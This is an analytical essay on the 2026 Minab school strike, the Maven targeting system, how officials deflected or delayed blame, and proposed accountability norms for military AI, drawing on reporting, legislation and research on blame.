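The stronger case against AI concerns speed. On the first day, US forces struck a target about every 86 seconds, and Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Without Maven, planners might have had a shorter list and more time for each site. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplified existing failures, though it did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. This is plausible, but hard to prove for one building. The Minab compound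 could have been high on a shorter list too, because Trump had made Iran's navy a priority. The DIA had not made it one, which may be why its information was so old.

Albergotti draws the opposite lesson, that the military used too little AI where it would have helped. A program that compared satellite images, or a simple web search, might have found the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. Central Command and Palantir seem to have agreed in part. After the strike, they and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the system, so it can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, and that Maven either lacked it in February or had a weaker version.

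Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, officers relied on a safeguard that Palantir did not think it had sold them, which looks like automation bias rather than fear of blame.

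### Who gained from each explanation

Most of those who offered an explanation had a stake in whether people accepted it. The table shows what each blamed and what they might gain from doing so. The last column is inference, since none of them has described their motives.

| Actor | Where it placed the blame | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Iran at first, then nobody | No American mistake to answer for during a war and before an election |
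| Pentagon and Central Command | Nobody, while the investigation continued | Time, and continued confidence in both commanders and Maven |
| DIA | Nobody in public; it referred questions to the Pentagon | No open quarrel with its superiors |
| Palantir | The underlying data, which it does not control | Its contracts and reputation |
| Anthropic, through an unnamed source | By implication, those who compiled the target lists | Distance from the deaths during its dispute with the Pentagon |
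| Anonymous officials | Old data, analysts, senior commanders or reliance on AI, depending on the source | Possibly protection for their own offices, or pressure to publish the findings |
| Critics | Hegseth's cuts, AI, the pace of the campaign or the war itself | Support for policies they already favoured |

Palantir had more to fear from lost sales than from lawsuits. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that the government shields military contractors from product liability, so the harm from defects falls on taxpayers and foreign civilians. In March the Pentagon had made Maven a "program of record", a long-term status meant to secure its funding. A finding that the software had caused the deaths of 123 children would have threatened that status and embarrassed the officials who had just granted it. Both Palantir and the Pentagon therefore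 wanted to avoid such a finding.

The DIA had a different reason to be cautious. Its previous director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job after a DIA assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. An agency in that position is convenient to blame because it is unlikely to dispute the accusation. According to the early leaks, the error came from the DIA's data, but Central Command's officers were supposed to check what they received. Nobody in authority publicly accused the agency of anything.

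Critics disagreed about whether to blame AI. A story in which the software chose the school helps those who want limits on military AI, but it hurts those who want Hegseth to answer for cutting the civilian-protection staff, because it gives him an excuse. Crootof, who belongs to the second group, wrote in April that blaming the technology would be tempting but mistaken, since the real fault was a bad process for choosing targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) had argued more bluntly on 8 March that debate about AI obscured the guilt of American humans.

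### Did officials use AI as a shield?

No leader publicly blamed AI for the Minab strike, although the column's complaint assumes that AI was protecting somebody. If leaders had relied on AI in order to have something else to blame, this was the occasion to use that excuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment. Cooper and later Pentagon officials emphasised that humans make the decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general with no part in the campaign, also said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

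The people who blamed AI were mainly outside critics and, months later, Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Even those sources spoke of "overreliance", which is a criticism of the people who relied on the software. That criticism gives a leader little protection from blame, because it leads people to ask who ordered a pace that left so little time to check.

Leaders may have stayed silent because they expected the excuse to backfire. A defense secretary who said that a machine had picked a school would risk being judged to have abdicated responsibility. The judges in the experiments seem to have reached that judgment, and the public would be much angrier than they were. If so, officials insisted on human control partly to avoid blame for having given it up. But they would also have said that humans were in control if it were simply true, and most of the evidence suggests that it was.

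"Human error" was also a comfortable explanation. The officials who spoke to the Times said that many officers across at least three organisations would have been responsible for verifying the data, but named none of them. When that many people contribute to a mistake, each can end up with little blame, and leaders who have this excuse don't need to blame software as well.

The law gives them another reason to call the strike a mistake. As Crootof explains, nobody is criminally liable for an act in war unless somebody acted willfully. A commander who honestly trusted bad data has a defence, whether the data came from an AI system or a paper folder. The UN mission's finding and CNN's report of ignored warnings could both undermine this defence, and AI does little to restore it, because a commander who knew the intelligence was old can hardly claim that the software hid its age.

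Trump once cited AI to deflect blame, though he didn't blame it for choosing the target. In a Fox News interview in July, he suggested that images showing fragments of an American missile at the site might be "AI generated", again without offering evidence. This may be a better excuse than blaming Maven, because it doesn't require admitting that US forces fired the missile.

The little direct evidence on why commanders used Maven concerns speed. CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings to get targets ready in time. Some may privately have felt safer with a recommendation on record, but a leader who had planned to blame the software would probably have mentioned it sooner. AI may also have protected leaders without their help, if arguments about Claude drew attention away from the staff cuts. A survey experiment could test this by describing the strike to two groups, mentioning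 AI to only one, and asking both how much they blame Hegseth.

### Denial and delay

Leaders avoided blame for Minab mostly by means other than blaming AI. Trump claimed that Iran was responsible and later doubted that there could ever be "a conclusive report", and either position made it unnecessary to blame faulty software. Klare reports that the White House had also maintained that every target in the campaign was a legitimate military one. Central Command came closest to an admission when Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

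As evidence accumulated, it became harder to deny responsibility but no harder to delay the inquiry. An official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that missiles had hit the school site. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, a thorough review of all the relevant intelligence, which the DIA usually carries out. A general from outside Central Command submitted his own report in April, and Central Command then kept it.

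A US official told CNN that the general's investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back so many years that they needed further study. One of Cohen's sources said instead that "the Pentagon was in damage control" and that its leaders wanted no repeat of the leaked assessment of Iran's nuclear sites. Lawmakers spent the summer demanding the findings. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays what Bloomberg reported on 15 October, that the report had been all but finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release it before 3 November. The official's explanation could account for a delay of a few months, but it accounts less well for holding back a nearly finished report. Officials sometimes avoid controversial announcements just before an election, but that is no reason to hold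 a report through the spring and summer. The Pentagon has not confirmed the plan.

A small calculation shows why waiting may be more attractive than blaming AI. Let *B* be the blame for publishing before the election with no excuse, and *d* the discount from blaming the software. Let *a* be the share of the blame that would still matter after the election, and *e* the extra blame for the delay, as a share of *B*. Waiting is better than publishing early with the AI excuse when

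*a* + *e* < 1 − *d*.

Suppose the excuse would remove 30 per cent of the blame, half of the blame would still matter after the vote, and the delay would add 10 per cent. With *B* at 100 units, publishing early and blaming AI brings 70 units of blame, while waiting brings 60. If the excuse removes no blame, as seemed to be the case for judges, publishing early brings the full 100. A leader who waits can still use the excuse, and would then bear only 45 units (0.5 × 70, plus 10 for the delay). These numbers are illustrative, and a cover-up that enrages people could make *e* much larger than 10 per cent.

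In Weaver's terms, delay keeps a damaging subject off the agenda. It requires control of the evidence, but no agent to take the blame. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so that only a handful of officers could read them. Some of that information might have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran to avoid another mistake. Blaming AI would have had drawbacks too, but it might have prompted someone to fix the database.

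Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, had asked Hegseth to give a publication date by 26 October. The midterm elections took place on 3 November, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently neither released the report nor announced when it would. Meanwhile, on 18 November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians and linked it to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. A supplier that advertises its software as a protection for civilians will be easier to blame the next time the software fails to protect them, so the new pitch could make Maven more useful as an excuse than it was in February.

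### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the war was still going on, the US military began planning a response to a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The report had circulated across the military, and its producers had used AI, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which again relied on anonymous sources.

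AI seems to have played a more fundamental role here than at Minab, because it helped to produce the false report about the ship, whereas the school's false label was a human mistake that passed through an AI system. Seizing or attacking a Chinese ship could also have started a confrontation between two nuclear powers, a different kind of harm from the deaths caused by attacking the wrong building. The most senior leaders would normally make such a decision, and they would have been acting on a claim about nuclear weapons, as George W. Bush did in 2003.

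If the operation had gone ahead, the president could have blamed the intelligence agencies for a false report, and the agencies could have blamed the software that helped write it. Bush had only the first excuse. The president would not have needed to know about the AI beforehand, so the second excuse could have existed without anyone in the White House seeking it.

Because no attack took place, there was little blame to shift, and the public heard nothing until September. The press accounts do not establish why anyone used AI for the report. Haste is a more likely reason than fear of blame, since software offers an analyst little protection from blame if the report's readers don't know about it.

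## Accountability norms that could remove the motive, 2012 to 2026

Governments have repeatedly declared since 2012 that humans remain responsible for what military AI does. A leader who wants an excuse will care more about what happens after a failure than about these declarations. A rule can weaken the blame motive only if it changes the blame discount, the override penalty or the chance that a forum will find out who decided what.

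### What governments have promised

The oldest of these rules is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2012). It required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), keeps those words. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the original's ambiguities.

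The phrase governs how a weapon is designed, so a weapon complies if it allows a commander to exercise judgment, whether or not the commander does. The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with "appropriate care", and it repeats a 2020 principle that personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use in the field. But the directive is internal policy, so all of these people answer to the defence secretary.

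The directive also exempts cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system, so it presumably does not cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, although the agency has played an active part in drone strikes abroad.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023, covers AI advisers because its definition of AI includes making predictions and generating recommendations. It calls on states to use military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and train personnel against automation bias. According to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures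 for Global Militaries*, 47 states had endorsed it within the year. These states promise to publicise their commitment, but no outside body checks whether they keep it.

In their statements of November 2024, the United States and China committed only to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither side agreed to inspections or penalties. A president who launched missiles because software had wrongly reported an incoming attack would have kept the promise. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision and to carrying it out.

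In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, Hegseth told the department to become "AI-first" and to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. He also wanted contracts to permit "any lawful use", which would stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions. Each flagship project has a single accountable leader, but that leader answers to superiors for progress, and so mainly for delays. In June President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Stephanie Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Officers under these orders can expect more trouble for ignoring the software than for trusting it.

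### What Congress proposed in 2026

In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the annual defence act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Pentagon would have to keep data on how systems selected targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

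Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also uses the key phrase, defining it as a commander's or operator's "ability" to "exercise informed human agency". This definition treats responsibility as something the equipment makes possible, whereas in ordinary speech a responsible person is someone who will have to answer for what happens. The bill sets no penalty for a commander who had the ability and did not use it.

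Kelly's bill would still make the defence secretary answer to Congress, through reports to its defence committees twice a year. The director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would also create an office to coordinate investigations of civilian harm, which may be its most useful provision given the cuts that preceded the Minab strike.

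Most of the Senate committee's language comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), argues that competition with China and Russia demands speed and that "speed must be matched with care". According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), the bill would require human oversight and a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Once a system met that threshold, a leader could cite the test result to justify the lack of human oversight.

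Other members wanted firmer limits on lethal force. *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, 2026) describes a House bill that would bar AI-enabled weapons from carrying out intentionally lethal strikes without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker. The bill would govern the weapon and its operator. A minister who approves a target list drawn up by software is already a human decision-maker, so the minister could still blame the software under the bill.

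### AI advice is never an excuse

A parliament or military court could announce in advance that it will judge anyone who follows an AI as though they had reached the same conclusion unaided. If leaders believed this, they would no longer expect following an AI to reduce their blame for mistakes. They would still use AI that made fewer mistakes than they did, but they would gain nothing from using AI that made more.

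Filler offers a moral basis for such a rule, arguing that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as opening fire on an unverified report. Navy practice provides a precedent. A captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision can lose her command, because it was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

Legislators can stop courts and committees from accepting reliance on AI as an excuse, but they cannot stop voters from accepting it. That limit may matter less than it seems, since the experiments on judges suggest that the public does not blame people much less for following an algorithm. The rule would then mainly correct leaders who expect less blame.

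Taken literally, the rule is also unfair, because a minister who checked a well-tested system and was misled deserves less blame than one who guessed. A milder version would give AI advice the same weight as identical advice from a human analyst. Leaders could still use advice to avoid blame, but they would have no reason to prefer AI advice over human advice.

If the rule is too harsh, it may deter leaders from using good AI. Suppose observers add 30 per cent to the blame whenever a machine was involved. A leader who errs 10 per cent of the time and cares only about blame will then reject any AI that errs more than 7.7 per cent of the time. Rejecting one that errs 8 per cent of the time leads to 20 extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Filler argues that a commander who keeps to a slower and less discriminating human process, when a more precise AI is available under rigorous constraints, has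 accepted avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety".

The rule also leaves the override penalty untouched, so a leader might still follow advice that was probably wrong.

### Equal review of followed and overridden advice

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. A defence ministry creates the same imbalance if it requires officers to justify overrides but not approvals. Under equal review, officers would have to explain approvals as fully as overrides, and reviewers would examine both at the same rate, including decisions that turned out well. The aim is to reduce the penalty for overriding.

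In a hypothetical case, officers receive 1,000 recommendations, follow 950 and override 50. If reviewers examine every override and 19 of the approvals, an officer who overrides is 50 times as likely to face questions as one who follows the recommendation. The reviewers could remove this imbalance with the same workload of 69 cases by examining 6.9 per cent of each group, or about 66 approvals and three or four overrides. But three or four cases are too few to show whether officers override wisely, so the reviewers would need more staff or several years of data.

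Kelly's bill contains part of this idea. It would require a report whenever an AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target, so an officer who caught a mistake would leave evidence that catching mistakes is useful. It would also let operators report doubts about a system "without fear of reprisal". The bill has no reporting category for officers who wrongly rejected good advice from an AI. This imbalance may be useful while most of the pressure on officers is to follow the software.

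Equal review can fail because journalists and opposition parties also scrutinize these decisions, and they will look into the override that let an attacker through and ignore a hundred sound ones. Officers may also learn to paste the software's summary into the box where they are meant to give reasons. Where people override badly, as most of the bail judges in one study did, making overrides safer for them could lead to more mistakes.

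### A named owner before the strike

Nobody feels fully responsible for a decision that many people share. Filler describes how AI splits a lethal decision into small technical steps, such as classifying an object and scoring confidence in the result, so that each participant feels like a contributor to a process. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's similar account of strikes planned with little AI. In their account, the officer who prepared the target blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the intelligence.

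Requiring one person to sign as owner before the strike would make blame harder to share and so reduce the blame discount, but the effect depends largely on who signs. In the earlier example, an AI and an approving officer each absorbed some of the blame and the leader kept 49 per cent. If the leader signs as owner, that share should rise towards 100 per cent. If the approving officer signs instead, the leader's share could fall well below 49 per cent, and the officer would become a moral crumple zone.

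Filler and Bo both expect blame to shift down the hierarchy if nobody prevents it. Filler describes "moral car washing", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control while their subordinates are held accountable. Bo warns that courts could wrongly hold the operators of AI targeting systems responsible, as happened to pilots in some aviation cases.

The person at the controls is sometimes the wrong person to hold accountable, even when everyone acts in good faith. Perry World House gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible for the aircraft, but if the computer failed during the launch, it would make more sense to look first at the people who approved the computer.

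Filler's principle that "responsibility follows authority" suggests making a named person responsible for each choice that shaped the strike. One person would sign for the pace of the campaign, another for the confidence level at which software may propose a target, and another for any decision to ignore a warning about old data. A minister who set the pace could then no longer blame the captain who approved the strike on the building.

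Speed can turn even a named owner's approval into a formality. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 342 targets a day, one person signing for all of them could not have examined each one, and ten people would have had about 34 each a day. Limiting how many targets one owner may approve would help, but it would also slow the campaign, and commanders bought the software to avoid delays.

### An independent inquiry with a fixed publication date

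A government that controls the inquiry into its own mistake can delay the findings until the public has lost interest, as the Pentagon's handling of the Minab report suggests. Under this norm, someone outside the chain of command would investigate any strike that killed more than a set number of civilians. The report would come out on a set date, such as 180 days after the strike, with only genuine secrets removed. Leaders could no longer choose a convenient time to release it, and they would expect a greater chance of exposure.

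A Dutch case shows how long an inquiry can take without such a date. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. An independent commission published its report in January 2025, more than seven years after the minister in charge at the time of the bombing had left office. The commission criticised the Dutch for depending on American intelligence about the target.

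A higher chance of being blamed for failures can by itself strengthen a leader's motive to avoid blame by delegating to AI. Suppose a leader errs 10 per cent of the time and cares as much about the harm from a failure as about full blame for it. The table shows the highest AI error rate this leader will accept as failures become more likely to bring any blame.

| Chance that a failure brings blame | With a 30% discount | With no discount |
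|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 10% |
| 100% | 11.8% | 10% |

A leader who is sure to face an inquiry has more use for an excuse. An inquiry that made blame certain would also have to cut the discount from 30 to about 10 per cent to leave the leader no more tolerant of the AI's mistakes than at the start. A good inquiry might well do that, since it would reveal whether the leader had ignored warnings or hurried the checks. An inquiry that examined only the software's errors would probably raise the discount.

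A leader may try to control an inquiry's terms of reference, as Bush did with his commission on Iraqi weapons. Classification is another way to avoid blame. Under Kelly's bill, Congress would learn about AI incidents in classified briefings. The bill would also model the reporting system on aviation's, which protects people who report mistakes so that others can learn from them. That is a sensible way to find software faults, but the same protection may not cover the witnesses a public inquiry needs, so the inquiry and the reporting system would have to run separately.

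### Responsibility for choosing and testing the system

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Bo notes that many people see the doctrine as a solution to the accountability gap. It applies poorly to software because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. An extended version would hold leaders accountable for their earlier decisions about which system to buy, how to have it tested, and where to allow people to use it.

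This would reduce the discount most for leaders who picked a poor system or skipped the tests. It would also give leaders a selfish reason to find out how often the software is wrong. Filler argues that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable "has not earned the authority" to delegate lethal action to it.

Leaders are safest not testing if they are liable only for risks they knew about, but testing protects them if they are also liable for risks they should have known about. Bo expects the law on AI in targeting to move in roughly this direction, away from intended attacks and towards known risks and failures to supervise. She adds that prosecutors might look beyond commanders to programmers and the officials who review whether new weapons are lawful. Proving that any of them caused a particular death would be difficult, and sometimes impossible if nobody can reconstruct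 why the system chose the target.

Leaders could use a system's test results as an excuse. Filler imagines a system trained in cities that reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile but is then used in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. The system has performed as it did in testing, so anyone who wants to deflect blame can produce a valid certificate. The extended doctrine would have to cover the decision to use the system in a new place as well as the decision to buy it. Another problem is that a weapon may stay in service for decades, and the minister who chose it will usually have left office before it fails.

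### Judging the process or the outcome

A forum can judge a leader by the quality of a decision or by its outcome. Psychologists have found that people confuse the two. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, participants rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient had died, even though the doctor could not have known more when making it. A commander who strikes on good evidence but hits a school by bad luck can expect to be judged similarly. This is one reason leaders want protection from blame for bad outcomes.

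Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under special conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they make up their minds, because once they have committed themselves they tend to defend what they did. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their decision than about a particular result. It also helps if people do not know which answer the audience prefers, because those who know tend to give that answer.

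An officer who is accountable to superiors committed to an "AI-first" force knows which answer they prefer. An inquiry after a strike can improve the decision only if the officer expected it beforehand.

In research relevant to AI advisers, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students on simulated flying tasks showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people who expected others to judge how they decided were less inclined to keep investing in a failing product than those who expected others to judge the result. This matters in war because leaders often continue a failing campaign rather than admit a mistake.

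Judging ministers by how they make decisions weakens the blame motive. If a careful minister is judged the same whether a strike succeeds or fails, failure brings no extra blame to avoid. This may also be the only fair way to judge a decision to start a war, because nobody can know whether the enemy would otherwise have attacked.

The objection is that leaders can hide behind a procedure just as they can behind a machine. Suppose the approved process requires commanders to consult the AI and record its confidence score. A forum that checks only whether the process was followed will completely excuse a commander who does both. Filler warns that AI makes this easier by automating the checks, so that officers come to mistake "certification for conscience".

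People can also learn things from outcomes that a procedure misses. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and three colleagues published a ten-month experiment with more than a thousand people who forecast world events. Those held accountable for accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for following good methods, and the gap grew over time. The second group was better at sharing useful knowledge, and people accountable for both had some of each group's advantages. However, forecasters get many results to learn from, while a head of government makes too few decisions about war to learn this way.

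A forum could apply both standards by reviewing a commander's error rate across hundreds of strikes and the reasoning behind any single strike. It would have to ask what the commander did to test the AI's assessment, which a completed checklist does not show.

### Is the accountability gap a choice?

All of these norms assume that someone can be held responsible. Filler is sure that someone can, and argues that any responsibility gap AI creates is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Weapons have never had intentions of their own, he says, and human decisions in combat have always been opaque. Software that records the factors behind its decisions may leave better evidence than a tired officer's memory, although people must still use that evidence to hold someone to account.

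In *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, a submission to a Pentagon advisory board, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that AI diffuses responsibility among designers, suppliers of training data, operators and commanders. It also dilutes responsibility, because none of them can fully predict what the system will do and people are fully responsible only for what they could foresee. When a soldier carries out a collective decision, at least the soldier can be held accountable. Lazar thinks losing this accountability matters even if the AI makes fewer mistakes, because the prospect of blame deters wrongdoing and people have reason to want someone to blame when it occurs.

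Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, accepts that there is an accountability gap but doubts that AI makes it worse. As Bo summarises his argument, a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank has committed no crime, and neither has one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. On this argument, autonomous weapons should worry us only if they leave more deaths for which no one is accountable than soldiers do. Bo replies that the gap is real but not inevitable. She argues that calling a strike a "mistake" often hides failures of the whole system, and that AI adds more layers that can hide them.

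Filler is most convincing about gaps that leaders could have closed. A ministry that buys an opaque system, cuts the staff who check it and names no one in charge has chosen to make blame hard to assign. But if a commander tests a system properly, uses it only where the tests apply, and it fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, Filler would still leave the moral burden with the commander. That burden is a reason for grief and for compensating the families, but it is a weak basis for punishment, and here Lazar and Heller seem right that something is missing.

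A leader who wants to avoid blame benefits mainly from avoidable gaps in accountability, because nobody can plan on a failure they can't foresee. The norms could therefore remove much of the motive without settling the philosophical dispute.

Mitja Sienknecht's 2024 article "Proxy Responsibility" proposes a way to deal with any responsibility gap that remains in decisions to go to war. One actor would take responsibility for the decisions of another that cannot bear it, such as an AI system. An AI oversight body, for example, could take on this role. Erskine provides some philosophical support, because she argues that formal organisations, as well as individuals, can have duties and deserve blame.

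The proposal would give victims and parliaments someone to address even when no individual was at fault. Whether it would weaken the blame motive depends on who the proxy is. If the head of government must take responsibility for the AI's part in a decision, delegating to the AI no longer reduces the blame they face. If a separate body takes responsibility, the leader gains a better scapegoat than software, because the body has a director who can resign. The body might still limit the damage, since people who must answer for an AI's mistakes have good reason to refuse a system they have not been allowed to test.
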